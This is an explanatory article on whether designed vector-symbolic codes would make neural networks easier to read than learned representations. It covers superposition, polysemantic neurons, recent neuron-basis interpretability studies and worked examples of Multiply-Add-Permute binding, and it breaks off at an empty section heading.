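# Would designed vector codes make neural networks easier to read than the codes they learn?

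## What it means to read a vector inside a network

A neural network computes by passing lists of numbers through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights learned in training, adds up the products and usually applies a simple nonlinear function, such as the ReLU, which turns negative values into zero. The units that produce these numbers are called neurons, and a neuron's output for a given input is its activation. The list of activations at one point in the network is an activation vector. Anything a language model extracts from a sentence, such as the fact that it is in French, has to pass through these vectors to affect the output. Reading a network means working out what information these vectors hold and how the network uses it.

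Reading a vector inside a trained network is hard because training leaves no record of which pattern of activity stands for what, and many patterns appear to share the same neurons. Vector-symbolic architectures (VSAs), which some researchers call hyperdimensional computing, are a family of codes that represent symbols as long vectors and combine them with fixed operations. Their designers decide in advance which vector stands for which symbol. Would networks built on such codes be easier to read than networks that learn their own, and how much capability would they lose?

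In a designed code, as in a learned one, the vectors for different symbols overlap. *A Survey on Hyperdimensional Computing aka Vector Symbolic Architectures, Part I* (2021) describes how vector symbolic architectures fit N symbols into vectors of far fewer than N dimensions, using the same geometry that trained networks seem to use. But the builder of a designed code has its codebook, the list that assigns a known vector to each symbol, while anyone reading a trained network has to estimate one.

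### Neurons, directions and dot products

The easiest network to read would give each concept its own neuron. In *Distributed Representations*, Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986) called this a local representation and thought it easy to understand, since the network's layout then matches the layout of the knowledge. Some trained neurons come close. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) point to neurons that detect curves in an image classifier, though they found neurons that respond to a single feature rare in large language models. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated features.

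A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as "is in French". No definition satisfies everyone. Elhage and colleagues considered three and leaned towards the third, a property that a large enough network would reliably dedicate a neuron to. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) use a stricter definition in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, where a structure in the vectors counts as a feature only if it both predicts the presence of a concept and causally affects the concept's expression.

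Whether a single coordinate is worth labelling depends on where in the network it sits. Current language models are transformers, which keep a running vector, the residual stream, for each piece of text. Successive blocks read from this vector and add their results to it. One kind of block, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), contains neurons in the ordinary sense. Each applies its own nonlinear function, which makes its axis different from all the other directions in the space. The residual stream has no such special axes. One could rotate every vector in it, undo the rotation in the weights that read them, and get identical outputs from completely different coordinates. Pessimism about polysemantic MLP neurons may also be overdone. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that these neurons give as sparse a set of features as sparse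 autoencoders (SAEs), which are separate networks trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few learned directions.

Much of the field nevertheless looks for directions. The working assumption is that an activation vector h is a weighted sum,

h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + f_N w_N,

where fᵢ is the value of feature i and wᵢ, its feature direction, is a vector of length one. The tool for getting a value back out is the dot product: multiply two vectors coordinate by coordinate and add up the results. For two vectors of length one this gives 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular, or orthogonal. Suppose h contains two features with values 3 and 2. If their directions are orthogonal, the dot product of h with w₁ is exactly 3. If the directions overlap by 0.1, it is 3 + 2 × 0.1 = 3.2, and the extra 0.2 is crosstalk from the second feature.

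A decoder is any procedure that recovers feature values from a vector. The dot product is a linear decoder. Linear decoders matter because a neuron in the next layer also computes a dot product before it applies its nonlinear function, so the network can pick up in one step whatever a linear decoder can select. Barez and colleagues treat the assumption behind the equation as a useful approximation. Researchers have steered models by adding single directions to their activations, but they have also found features that spread over curved surfaces or interact nonlinearly.

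A polysemantic neuron responds to several features, but this does not prove that the features' directions overlap. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) give a two-neuron example in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. If two features lie along the two neuron axes, each neuron responds to one feature. If both directions are rotated by 45 degrees, each neuron responds to both features, yet the directions are still orthogonal and rotating them back loses no information. Superposition is the stronger condition in which overlapping directions carry more recoverable features than the space has dimensions. Barez and colleagues point out that superposition remains a hypothesis in large language models, since polysemantic neurons can have other causes.

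### Why directions are plentiful

A space of m dimensions has room for at most m mutually orthogonal directions, but far more if small overlaps are tolerable. *High-Dimensional Vector Semantics* (2018) shows this with vectors whose entries are random signs, scaled to length one. Two such vectors have the same sign in about half their entries, so the positive and negative terms in their dot product nearly cancel. *Quasi-Orthogonality and Polysemy* (Svozil, 2025) derives the size of the remaining overlap. The squares of a unit vector's m coordinates add up to 1, so in a random vector each square averages 1/m, and the typical overlap with any fixed direction is 1/√m. In 10,000 dimensions that is 0.01.

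Overlaps much larger than this are extremely rare. For random-sign vectors, the chance that a given pair overlaps by more than ε is below 2e^(−mε²/2). With m = 10,000 and ε = 0.1, this is about 4 in 10²², so one could draw tens of billions of vectors before expecting a single pair to overlap by more than 0.1. At any fixed tolerance, the number of available directions grows exponentially with m. Svozil warns that this geometric fact does not show that a trained network uses all those directions.

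A network also could not use all those directions at once. If k features of equal strength are present in m dimensions and their overlaps are random, the crosstalk on each reading has a typical size of √((k−1)/m) relative to a feature's strength. In 10,000 dimensions, a hundred features give an error of about 10%, and 2,500 features give about 50%. It is therefore important that features are sparse, meaning that most are absent from most inputs. A sentence about French tax law leaves the features for baseball and Python code at zero, and a feature at zero adds no crosstalk. The formula is an average over random codes, and a learned code could do worse or better. It would do worse if the overlaps all had the same sign, because they would add up in full instead of partly cancelling. It could do better because training may reduce the overlap between features that often occur together.

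### Sixteen coloured shapes

There is more than one way to use this room. In a 1989 example from neuroscience, Simon Thorpe compared four codes for sixteen stimuli (four shapes in four colours), using neurons that are either on or off. *Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023), an informal note with the same title as the 1986 chapter, works through the four codes again with interpretability in mind.

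The local code uses one neuron for each of the sixteen stimuli. A linear readout can select any set of stimuli by giving weight to their neurons and none to the rest. For example, it can respond to black circles and white triangles while ignoring black triangles and white circles. The code can also represent several objects at once.

The compositional code has four colour neurons and four shape neurons, so a green square turns on two of the eight. A readout can now select "green" or "square" from a single neuron, and green squares by requiring both. But it can no longer select only black circles and white triangles. To do so, the weights for black plus circle and for white plus triangle would each have to sum to more than the threshold, while those for black plus triangle and for white plus circle would each have to sum to less. The first two sums use the same four weights as the last two,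 so both pairs of sums have the same total, which can't be both above and below twice the threshold.

Showing two objects together causes another problem, because a red circle beside a blue square turns on the same four neurons as a red square beside a blue circle. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (Wattenberg and Viégas, 2024) describes the same problem with adding feature directions. A duck perched on a capybara and a capybara perched on a duck produce the same sum. VSAs have a binding operation to keep such cases distinct.

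In return, the compositional code is more economical for both the network and anyone reading it. A rule learned for green things carries over to green things of a new shape. The reader has to understand eight neurons here instead of sixteen, and the gap widens quickly as the number of properties grows. Ten properties with four values each would need forty neurons in a compositional code and more than a million in a local one.

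The dense code needs only four neurons, because four on-off neurons have 2⁴ = 16 patterns, one for each stimulus. Anyone with a lookup table can read it without error, but a linear readout generally cannot select a colour or a shape from it. The code also has no pattern left for an intermediate stimulus, such as a purple square with rounded corners. There are 65,536 possible sets of the 16 stimuli. When stimuli come one at a time, a single linear readout with a threshold can select any of these sets from the local code, but only 6,902 of them from the compositional code and 1,882 from the dense code.

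Thorpe's last code mixes the two approaches. It keeps colour and shape separate, but the colours share one group of neurons and the shapes share another. Green might be neurons A and B together, and square D and E together. Each neuron is polysemantic, so labelling neurons one by one doesn't tell the reader which colour or shape is present, but a linear readout that adds A and B and requires both to be active will detect green. This works as long as only one colour appears at a time. If A is also active for red and B for blue, a red object next to a blue one would trigger the readout for green.

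### Two claims on the same room

Olah argues that these codes don't fall on a single scale from local to distributed but differ in two separate respects, composition and superposition, which compete. A group of m on-off neurons has 2^m possible states. Representing n features that can occur in any combination takes 2^n states, so m neurons can represent at most m such features. If only one item ever occurs at a time, the same neurons can represent 2^m items, although retrieving them takes a nonlinear decoder. Thorpe's four dense neurons could therefore represent at most four freely combining features, or sixteen mutually exclusive stimuli.

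Sparsity eases the conflict. If at most three of 1,000 features are ever present together, they form about 167 million combinations. Twenty-eight on-off neurons have 268 million states, so by this count they are enough, whereas features that combined freely would need 1,000 neurons. Olah calls the states that would have stood for four or more features at once "holes", which other features can occupy. The count guarantees only that the patterns are distinct and doesn't measure how hard they are to decode. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks that pack in more features as the features become sparser.

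Language is plausibly a very sparse domain, since most of the people, places and topics a model has to represent don't come up in any given sentence. If so, we should expect the vectors in a network that uses its width efficiently to overlap a good deal, and a designed code that avoided all overlap would have room for fewer features.

### Four tests of legibility

Thorpe's codes also show why "readable" is too imprecise a term. Someone with the lookup table can decode the dense code perfectly, but without the table the code is close to opaque. In the local code, a linear probe, which is a linear readout trained to detect a chosen property, will find "red" by adding up the neurons for the four red stimuli. Yet Olah doubts that this code should count as having a red feature.

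Shi and colleagues sort claims about features into six levels, which come down to four tests of whether a feature is legible.

The feature's value must be decodable from the vector. The weakest claim is that some decoder does better than a guess that ignores the vector. The next, stronger claim is that a decoder of a stated kind recovers the value to within a stated error. How much can be recovered depends heavily on the kind of decoder. In one of the survey's examples, two on-off features share a single dimension, where one adds 1 and the other subtracts 1. If each is present 5 per cent of the time, independently of the other, a ReLU decoder recovers about 95 per cent of each feature's variance and fails only when both are present. The best linear decoder recovers at most half, however rare the features are. A failed linear probe is therefore weak evidence that a feature is absent.

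The reader must also identify the direction, which means recovering wᵢ itself from samples of activations, though not its order in the list, sign or scale. This differs from decoding, because someone with labelled examples of French text can train a probe that detects French without finding the directions that generated the vectors.

Changing the feature must also change behaviour as predicted, through the pathway that the explanation names. Svozil points out that a successful probe shows that the information is linearly available, but not whether the model uses that direction. Wattenberg and Viégas cite several studies in which the best direction for predicting a behaviour differed from the best one for steering it. Shi and colleagues separately list a related claim, that replacing the whole activation vector with its reconstruction leaves the model's behaviour intact. Testing that claim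 checks a set of features together, so it does not show what any one of them does.

In the last and hardest test, the account must predict both what happens inside the network and what it outputs, in cases nobody used to fit the account. A reconstruction can preserve the network's behaviour on familiar inputs while computing the answer in a different way, and their behaviour would differ on new cases.

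Meeting one level does not necessarily mean meeting those below it. A designed code's codebook guarantees identification by construction, at least for the vectors that the code's makers put into the network. It also makes decoding easier because it lists the vectors to look for, though crosstalk remains. It helps much less with the other two tests. Layers trained downstream of the code may read it along directions that the codebook does not list, or compute without using it, and only an intervention would reveal this.

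## How training packs features into shared directions

The makers of a designed code choose vectors that overlap, whereas any overlap in a trained network must come from training. Elhage and colleagues showed that training can produce such overlap, using networks small enough to inspect completely and artificial inputs whose features they had defined.

### A network whose features are known

Each input to their toy model is a list f of N feature values. A value is zero most of the time and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. Write p for the chance that a given feature is present. The encoder multiplies the list by a matrix W, which gives a shorter vector of m numbers,

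h = Wf.

This is the weighted sum from the previous section, with the feature directions w₁, w₂ and so on as the columns of W. The readout takes the dot product of h with each feature direction, adds a learned constant bᵢ, called the bias, and applies a ReLU:

reading of feature i = ReLU(wᵢ·h + bᵢ).

The same directions serve for writing and for reading, which leaves no doubt about which direction belongs to which feature. Training then adjusts W and the biases to minimise the loss,

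L = Σᵢ Iᵢ (fᵢ − reading of feature i)²,

added up over many inputs. The weight Iᵢ is the feature's importance, a stand-in for how much the feature would help with a real task. A detector for floppy ears is worth a lot to a network that has to tell dog breeds apart, and other detectors would barely change its score.

Whether training makes features share dimensions depends on how sparse the features are. Given five features of unequal importance and two dimensions, training assigns perpendicular directions to the two most important features and drops the other three if the features are usually present. When each feature is absent 80 per cent of the time, the network keeps four of them as two antipodal pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it keeps all five, and their directions form a pentagon. In a larger version with twenty features and five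 dimensions, the less important features shared dimensions first, and the most important ones did so only when the inputs became sparser still. A comparison network without the ReLU kept only the five most important features and never made them share dimensions.

Why should one ReLU make so much difference? For the linear network the loss behaves like the sum of two terms:

Σᵢ Iᵢ (1 − |wᵢ|²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ (wᵢ·wⱼ)².

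The first term shrinks as more features get a direction of full length. The second, crosstalk, grows with the overlaps between features. With two equally important features and one dimension, storing one and dropping the other gives a total of 1. Storing both, one as +1 and the other as −1, brings the first term to zero, but each feature overlaps the other by −1, so the crosstalk is 2. Shrinking both weights lowers the total to 1 at best, so sharing the dimension is never better than dropping a feature.

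With the ReLU added, if only one of the two features is present, with value 1, the crosstalk of −1 on the other reading becomes 0. Storing both features then causes no error, while dropping one still causes an error of 1 when that feature is present. Negative overlap is harmless whenever features arrive one at a time, and the sparser the features, the larger the share of non-empty inputs that contain only one.

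Small positive overlaps do nearly as little harm, because a negative bias can push the unwanted reading to zero or below. But the bias also lowers the wanted readings. Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon overlap by 0.31. A bias of −0.31 brings the neighbours' readings to zero, but a feature with value 1 then reads as 0.69. Lengthening the directions can correct this for one feature value but not for all values.

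If all features are equally important, minimising this kind of crosstalk is much like placing mutually repelling points on a sphere, and the trained directions form triangles, pentagons and tetrahedra. Elhage and colleagues suspected that such regular shapes were at least partly a product of the toy set-up.

### Two features on a line, three in a plane

In the smallest case, the previous section's example from Shi and colleagues, two on-off features share one dimension. Each feature is present independently with probability p, and the shared dimension holds h = f₁ − f₂. The decoder computes f₁ as ReLU(h) and f₂ as ReLU(−h).

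| f₁, f₂ | Probability | h | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | (1 − p)² | 0 | 0, 0 |
| 1, 0 | p(1 − p) | 1 | 1, 0 |
| 0, 1 | p(1 − p) | −1 | 0, 1 |
| 1, 1 | p² | 0 | 0, 0 |

Only the last row goes wrong, so the average squared error on each feature is p². An on-off feature has variance p(1 − p), and the share of it that the decoder explains is

1 − p²/(p(1 − p)) = 1 − p/(1 − p).

This comes to 75 per cent at p = 0.2, 89 per cent at p = 0.1 and 99 per cent at p = 0.01.

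Sparsity doesn't help a linear decoder. The variance of h is 2p(1 − p), half of it from each feature, and the covariance of h with f₁ is p(1 − p). The best linear prediction of f₁ from h explains a share of f₁'s variance equal to their squared correlation, which is p²(1 − p)² divided by 2p²(1 − p)², or one half regardless of p. It can't do better because a linear readout can't separate out the other feature's contribution to h.

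The same example shows how importance and sparsity trade off. Suppose f₁ has importance 1 and f₂ has importance I, between 0 and 1. Storing f₁ alone and always reading f₂ as absent gives an average loss of Ip. Sharing gives an average loss of (1 + I)p², because both features are misread when both are present. Sharing is therefore better when p is below I/(1 + I). This threshold is one half if the features are equally important, and about 9 per cent if f₂ is a tenth as important as f₁. These figures depend on the decoder. If it read the dropped feature as its average value instead of zero, the threshold for equally important features would fall to a third.

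As p passes the threshold, the best arrangement switches abruptly from one feature to two. Elhage and colleagues trained ten networks for each of many combinations of sparsity and importance, using their graded features, and found the same kind of boundary. They compare it to a phase change in physics.

More can go wrong when three features share a plane. In this example, their directions are 120 degrees apart, so each pair overlaps by −½, and their values are zero or positive. If only the first feature is present, with value 2, the dot products are 2, −1 and −1, and the ReLU sets the negative ones to zero, so all three readings are correct. If the first two are both present with value 2, each lowers the other's reading by 1, so both read as 1. With values of 3 and 1, the stronger feature reads as 2.5 and the weaker one as 0. If all three are present in equal strength, their contributions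 cancel and h is zero, as it is for an empty input, so no decoder can tell the two inputs apart.

The failures with two features are less serious, because the information is still in h. Every point in the plane can be written in exactly one way as a non-negative mix of at most two of these three directions. A decoder that assumed at most two features were present could therefore recover both values exactly, but the ReLU readout does not.

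An overlap of magnitude one half is far larger than those in a long random code. It does no harm here when only one feature is active at a time, because training has made every overlap negative. In a random codebook, about half of the overlaps would be positive.

### Neurons that mix features for other reasons

This crowding makes polysemantic neurons unavoidable, since there are more features than neurons. But neurons can also be polysemantic without crowding, as with the rotated orthogonal features in the previous section. The nonlinear function in an MLP makes training more likely to align features with neurons, but doesn't guarantee it. A single rotation can restore one feature per neuron if the feature directions are orthogonal, but not if there are more features than dimensions.

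Mixing can also be an accident of training. Weights start at random values, so two unrelated features may both start out weakly activating the same neuron, and training may strengthen both connections while other neurons go unused. If 100 features were each assigned at random to one of 1,000 neurons, about five pairs would share a neuron. With 10,000 neurons, there would still be roughly a 40 per cent chance of at least one such pair. Training might separate the pair later, but the pressure to do so is weak if the two features rarely occur together. This overlap is not superposition in the sense used here, because the layer has dimensions to spare.

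Some neurons may look mixed only because the reader has split one concept into several or hasn't recognised what the examples have in common. A count of polysemantic neurons is therefore a poor measure of superposition. This matters because such neurons were much of the reason people thought trained networks were illegible.

### How illegible are trained neurons?

Arora and colleagues studied how many neurons a model needs for one particular job. Their main test used Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model from Meta, and sentence openings such as "The parents", which takes "are", and "The parent", which takes "is". They estimated each neuron's effect on the model's preference for the right verb and kept only the neurons with the largest effects. A set of neurons counts as a good circuit if the preference remains when all the other neurons are fixed at their average values, and disappears when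 the circuit's own neurons are fixed instead. A circuit of about 200 neurons came close to perfect on both measures and was as small as the circuits built from SAE features.

Earlier comparisons favoured SAEs partly because they measured the output of the MLP block rather than the neurons' own activations. That output comes after a further matrix has mixed the neurons together and written the result into the residual stream, where no axis is special. Using the neurons' activations made the circuits about a hundred times smaller, and a better method of estimating each neuron's effect removed the SAEs' remaining advantage.

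A small circuit shows that few neurons matter for the task, but each of those neurons may still represent more than one thing. A second experiment gives more direct evidence of what neurons represent. When the model had to name the capital of the state containing a given city, small groups of neurons represented separate steps, such as getting from the city to its state, and changing their activations changed the answer.

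In October 2026, Nick Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* made the much broader claim that the field had misread its founding examples. Many of these came from InceptionV1, an image classifier whose last layer had looked hopelessly mixed. In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah found a circuit that appeared to spread a car feature across a set of dog neurons, and the field took it as an example of superposition. Cammarata now reports that no later part of the network uses that combination of neurons, so the network was not storing a car feature there.

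When Cammarata also retrained the classifier with later improvements to its architecture, at the same size and on the same data, between 99 and 100 per cent of the neurons in the last layer became easy to interpret. In versions spanning a 300-fold range of sizes, the smaller networks had broader neurons rather than neurons that combined unrelated things. For example, a smaller network had one neuron for cars in general where a larger network had several for different kinds of car. This is hard to reconcile with the toy model's prediction that a network with limited capacity will pack unrelated features together as long as they are sparse.

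Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately, as two poles. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model from Alibaba, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90 per cent of poles have one main job, about 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. In an automated project that Cammarata started at OpenAI in 2023, only about 1.7 per cent of neurons were rated interpretable, even by the most generous measure.

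The two estimates are far apart partly because of better tools and newer models, and partly because they depend on what counts as one job. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then grew to detect "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who had watched it grow would call this one job with offshoots, while someone who saw only the final examples might well call the neuron polysemantic. The figure also depends on how many weak activations one includes. Cammarata presents the essay as a working hypothesis and warns against putting too much confidence in the number.

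In November, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) published more systematic data in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each piece of text, or token, to a few small groups of neurons called experts. Switching off the weakest 92.2 per cent of the expert activations raised the model's loss by only 2.9 per cent. The researchers then had AI agents write descriptions of neurons. Given a description, a second model could distinguish passages on which the neuron fired from random text with 95 per cent accuracy, though this is a fairly easy test. In a harder test, they used the description to simulate a neuron's strong activations token by token, which repaired 73 per cent of the repairable damage from switching the neuron off. Some neurons remained polysemantic.

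All those sparsity figures come from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tests whether they hold more widely by measuring how many neurons each of 23 open models needs per token to keep the rise in loss at 2.9 per cent. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed falls from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, but the number rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Larger models are therefore sparser in proportion, yet a reader following everything that happens on one token has about twenty times as many neurons to examine. The study does not yet test the estimate that 90 per cent of poles have one main job.

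Most of this work labels a neuron by what makes it fire. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic, looks instead at what a neuron contributes when it fires. An MLP neuron always adds the same vector to the residual stream, multiplied by its activation. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B fires for both a password-cracking tool, John the Ripper, and the author of the fourth Gospel. It looks polysemantic by its inputs, but in both cases it contributes the name "John". In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less.

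That figure doesn't confirm Cammarata's, because a neuron can fire for several unrelated reasons and still have a single output. It is still encouraging, since the output is the part that the rest of the network uses. Facts were spread across more neurons than single concepts were. It usually took changes to many neurons before the model got a fact wrong, although those neurons generally stood for something related to the fact. A reader could recognise what the individual neurons stood for but would still have to work out how they combine to represent the fact.

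The companion study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), provides some causal evidence. Adding the output vectors of chosen neurons steered models about as well as trained steering methods did.

### Where features could still be crowded

These findings weaken the case for superposition among MLP neurons. They are much weaker evidence about the residual stream, which may work differently. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects this kind of compression only in the residual stream. Linsefors argues that overlap at every stage would create too much noise, and that correcting the errors would probably take more resources than the overlap saved. The residual stream also needs compression much more. One piece of evidence is that a method for splitting trained weights into components found fewer active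 components in the MLPs than there are neurons. The rest is an argument about what efficient networks should do, and it applies to networks close to full capacity.

Readable neurons may make crowding in the residual stream more likely. Each of the 32 MLP blocks in Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 neurons, which all write into the same 4,096-dimensional residual stream. If most neurons in even one block contribute something distinct, their output vectors have to overlap. Superposition also requires that some decoder can recover the separate values. Many neurons may write nearly the same thing, or later layers may need only a coarse summary of what the neurons wrote.

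If the residual stream is crowded, labelling every neuron would not be enough to read the network. The direct connection between two features depends on how much the direction the earlier one writes to overlaps with the direction the later one reads from. In a crowded space these overlaps are rarely zero, so unrelated features end up connected. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) calls such connections interference weights when they are useless or harmful to the model's behaviour. Anthropic had earlier found that many connections between features in Claude 3.5 Haiku went unused over millions of tokens because the two features were never active together. Interference would explain this, but there was no further evidence for it when Anthropic suggested it, and the 2026 paper assumes superposition.

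A more basic doubt is whether models compute with directions at all. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single vector that steers a language model towards a different task at each of four strengths, and pairs of vectors that each steer towards one task but, added together, steer towards an unrelated one. If a direction's effect depends this much on its length and on what else is present, we can't count features by counting directions, and it becomes unclear what superposition would mean. Hewitt grants that linear probes and additive steering work well, so directions do capture a good deal of what a model represents. But it is still unknown whether they are the units that a large model computes with, and the superposition hypothesis remains open until that is settled.

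## How a vector-symbolic code is built and read

After choosing the vectors for a designed code, its makers must decide how to combine them. Adding vectors records what is present but not which property belongs to which object. The sum for a red circle beside a blue square, for example, doesn't show which shape is red. *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks* (Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber, 2020) traces this difficulty back to Frank Rosenblatt in 1961. In 1988 Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn went further and argued that neural networks could not compose symbols into structures the way programs do. Vector-symbolic codes grew out of replies to such objections.

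### From tensor products to vectors of fixed length

In 1990, Paul Smolensky replied with the tensor product representation, which splits a structure into roles and fillers. A role is a slot, such as "currency", and its filler is whatever occupies the slot, such as "dollar". To bind a role vector r to a filler vector f, one multiplies every coordinate of r by every coordinate of f and writes the results in a table called the outer product, with rᵢfⱼ in row i and column j. Adding the tables for all the pairs, entry by entry, gives a single table for the whole structure.

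The filler of r can be read by multiplying each row i by rᵢ and adding up the rows. If r has length one, its own pair contributes exactly f. A second pair, with role r′ and filler f′, contributes f′ multiplied by the dot product of r and r′. That dot product is zero if the roles are orthogonal, so the result is exactly f. A table can also take the place of a filler, so structures can contain other structures, and none of this needs training.

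Tensor products grow quickly with each level of binding. Binding two vectors of 100 coordinates gives 10,000 numbers, binding the result to another role gives a million, and one more level gives 100 million. Gayler, in *Vector Symbolic Architectures Answer Jackendoff's Challenges for Cognitive Neuroscience*, calls tensor products "thoroughly impractical" for this reason.

Tony Plate found a way to stop the growth, first published in 1991. As Plate (1995), in *Holographic Reduced Representations*, describes it, the method replaces the outer product with circular convolution, which compresses the table back into a vector of the original length. For two vectors a and b with three coordinates each, the bound vector z is

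z₀ = a₀b₀ + a₁b₂ + a₂b₁

z₁ = a₀b₁ + a₁b₀ + a₂b₂

z₂ = a₀b₂ + a₁b₁ + a₂b₀.

Each of the nine products in the table appears in one of three sums, and only the sums are kept. A bound pair therefore has no more entries than either of its members, so it can itself serve as a filler without lengthening the code. The drawback is that the reverse operation, circular correlation, returns the filler plus noise even when the vector holds only one pair. With Plate's random vectors, the noise is about as large as the filler. Plate therefore added a separate memory that holds clean copies of all the known vectors and returns the closest one. This works because the noise points in no particular direction, so it resembles none of the stored vectors.

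Two codes from later in the 1990s made binding simpler. Pentti Kanerva's binary spatter code uses vectors of bits and binds them with exclusive-or (XOR), which gives 0 where two bits agree and 1 where they differ. This takes one operation per coordinate, and binding with the same vector a second time restores the original bits exactly. Ross Gayler's Multiply-Add-Permute, from 1998, does the same with +1 and −1 and ordinary multiplication. It keeps only the diagonal of Smolensky's table, a₀b₀, a₁b₁ and a₂b₂. The diagonal is enough for vectors of signs because anyone who knows a and the products can work out b. Gayler also made permutation, which reorders the coordinates, a basic operation of the code because it is useful for nested records.

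### One code, step by step

Multiply-Add-Permute is the easiest of these codes to follow by hand. The first step is to make a codebook that lists each symbol, whether role or filler, with its own m randomly drawn signs.

Binding multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate, written here as ⊙. With eight coordinates it might look like this:

| | |
|---|---|
| currency | + − + + − − + − |
| dollar | + + − + − + − − |
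| currency ⊙ dollar | + − − + + − − + |

Multiplying the bottom row by "currency" again gives back "dollar", because every sign times itself is +1. Binding and unbinding are therefore the same operation. The bound vector agrees with each of its factors in four of eight places, which is no better than chance, so someone who looked for "dollar" directly in it would not find it.

Bundling is ordinary addition. Unlike a product, a sum resembles each vector in it. Multiplication distributes over addition, as in school algebra: a ⊙ (b + c) = a ⊙ b + a ⊙ c. This makes records readable, because a single multiplication unbinds every pair in a bundle at once.

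Neither operation keeps track of order, since a ⊙ b equals b ⊙ a and a + b equals b + a. For that the code uses a fixed permutation ρ, for example moving every coordinate one place along and the last one to the front. The sequence dollar, peso, euro becomes

ρ(ρ(dollar)) + ρ(peso) + euro.

A shifted vector looks like a fresh random vector, so "peso" in second place does not resemble "peso" in third place. The first item is read by undoing the shift twice, which returns "dollar" to its original form and leaves the other two items scrambled.

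The last step is clean-up. *Efficient Decoding of Compositional Structure in Holistic Representations* (Kleyko, Bybee and colleagues, 2023) describes the simplest form of clean-up, which takes the dot product of the noisy vector with every vector in the codebook and returns the symbol with the largest result. Dividing each dot product by m gives a score that is 1 for a perfect match and close to 0 for an unrelated symbol. More elaborate decoders also subtract the items they have already identified.

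### Reading the currency from a record

A standard example in this field, due to Kanerva, stores a few facts about a country in one vector. With m = 10,000, let

H = country ⊙ USA + currency ⊙ dollar + capital ⊙ Washington.

Every coordinate of H is a sum of three signs, so it is −3, −1, +1 or +3. None of the six symbols is visible in H, because each is hidden in a product. To ask for the currency, multiply by its role:

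currency ⊙ H = dollar + currency ⊙ country ⊙ USA + currency ⊙ capital ⊙ Washington.

The first term is the answer and the other two are crosstalk. Kanerva (2009) explains in *Hyperdimensional Computing* that the crosstalk is harmless because such products resemble nothing in the codebook and act as random noise.

The vectors' randomness and length determine the size of that noise. In the score for "dollar", the first term contributes exactly 1. Each of the other two contributes only the chance overlap of two random vectors, which has mean 0 and, at this length, a standard deviation of 0.01. "Dollar" therefore scores 1 give or take √2 × 0.01, or about 0.014. For an unrelated symbol such as "peso", all three terms are random, so the score is 0 give or take √3 × 0.01, or about 0.017. In a codebook of 1,000 symbols, the highest-scoring wrong symbol would typically score about 0.06, so in practice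 clean-up will always return "dollar".

One can also use the same record to find which role a symbol fills. Multiplying H by "dollar" gives "currency" plus noise. If one asks for a role that isn't in the record, such as "president", every score is near zero, but simple clean-up would still return the highest-scoring symbol, at 0.06. A reader therefore needs a threshold to tell whether an answer exists, and around 0.5 would work here.

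Kanerva's best-known question about such records is "What is the dollar of Mexico?". Let M hold the matching facts for Mexico, with "peso" as the currency. The product H ⊙ M has nine terms. Matching roles cancel, so one of the terms is dollar ⊙ peso. Multiplying the product by "dollar" therefore gives "peso" plus eight terms of crosstalk, without the query having to name the currency role. "Peso" scores 1, give or take 0.028.

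Schlegel, Neubert and Protzel (2020) point out in *A Comparison of Vector Symbolic Architectures* that this shortcut works only when binding is its own inverse. In other codes, one must first find the role that "dollar" plays in H and then unbind that role from M. This two-step method is slower but has advantages in any code. Cleaning up "currency" after the first step removes the noise from H, and the spread falls back to 0.014. The method also leaves a record of the relation behind the answer, which the shortcut does not.

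### How the other codes bind

Schlegel and colleagues compared eleven implementations of vector-symbolic codes. These are the main binding rules, with tensor products for comparison.

| Code | Each coordinate | Binding | Unbinding | Filler of a single pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tensor product | real number | outer product, m² numbers | multiply the table by the role | exact |
| Holographic reduced representation | random real number | circular convolution | circular correlation | approximate |
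| Its Fourier version | angle | add angles | subtract angles | exact |
| Binary spatter code | 0 or 1 | XOR | XOR | exact |
| Multiply-Add-Permute | +1 or −1 | multiply coordinates | multiply coordinates | exact |
| Matrix binding | real number or sign | multiply the filler by the role's matrix | multiply by the inverse matrix | exact |
| Sparse block code | one 1 in each block, otherwise 0 | add positions within each block | subtract positions | exact |

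The codes in the table are more alike than they look. If +1 stands for an angle of 0 degrees and −1 for 180 degrees, multiplying signs is the same as adding angles. Multiply-Add-Permute is therefore the Fourier version with only two angles allowed, and the binary spatter code is the same code with different labels for the two values. In a sparse block code, the position of the 1 within its block corresponds to the angle. *Efficient Hyperdimensional Computing with Modular Composite Representations* (Angioli, Kymn and colleagues, 2025) studies codes that fall between the two-angle and Fourier versions and allow any chosen number of equally spaced angles.

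Two differences matter to a reader. Plate's original code returns a noisy filler even from a single pair. An exact inverse exists, but Schlegel and colleagues note that the approximate inverse handles noise better. Matrix binding preserves which vector was the role and which was the filler, and the order in which two roles are applied affects the result. However, it can require very large matrices, since a full matrix for one role has 100 million entries at m = 10,000.

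### What the sign throws away

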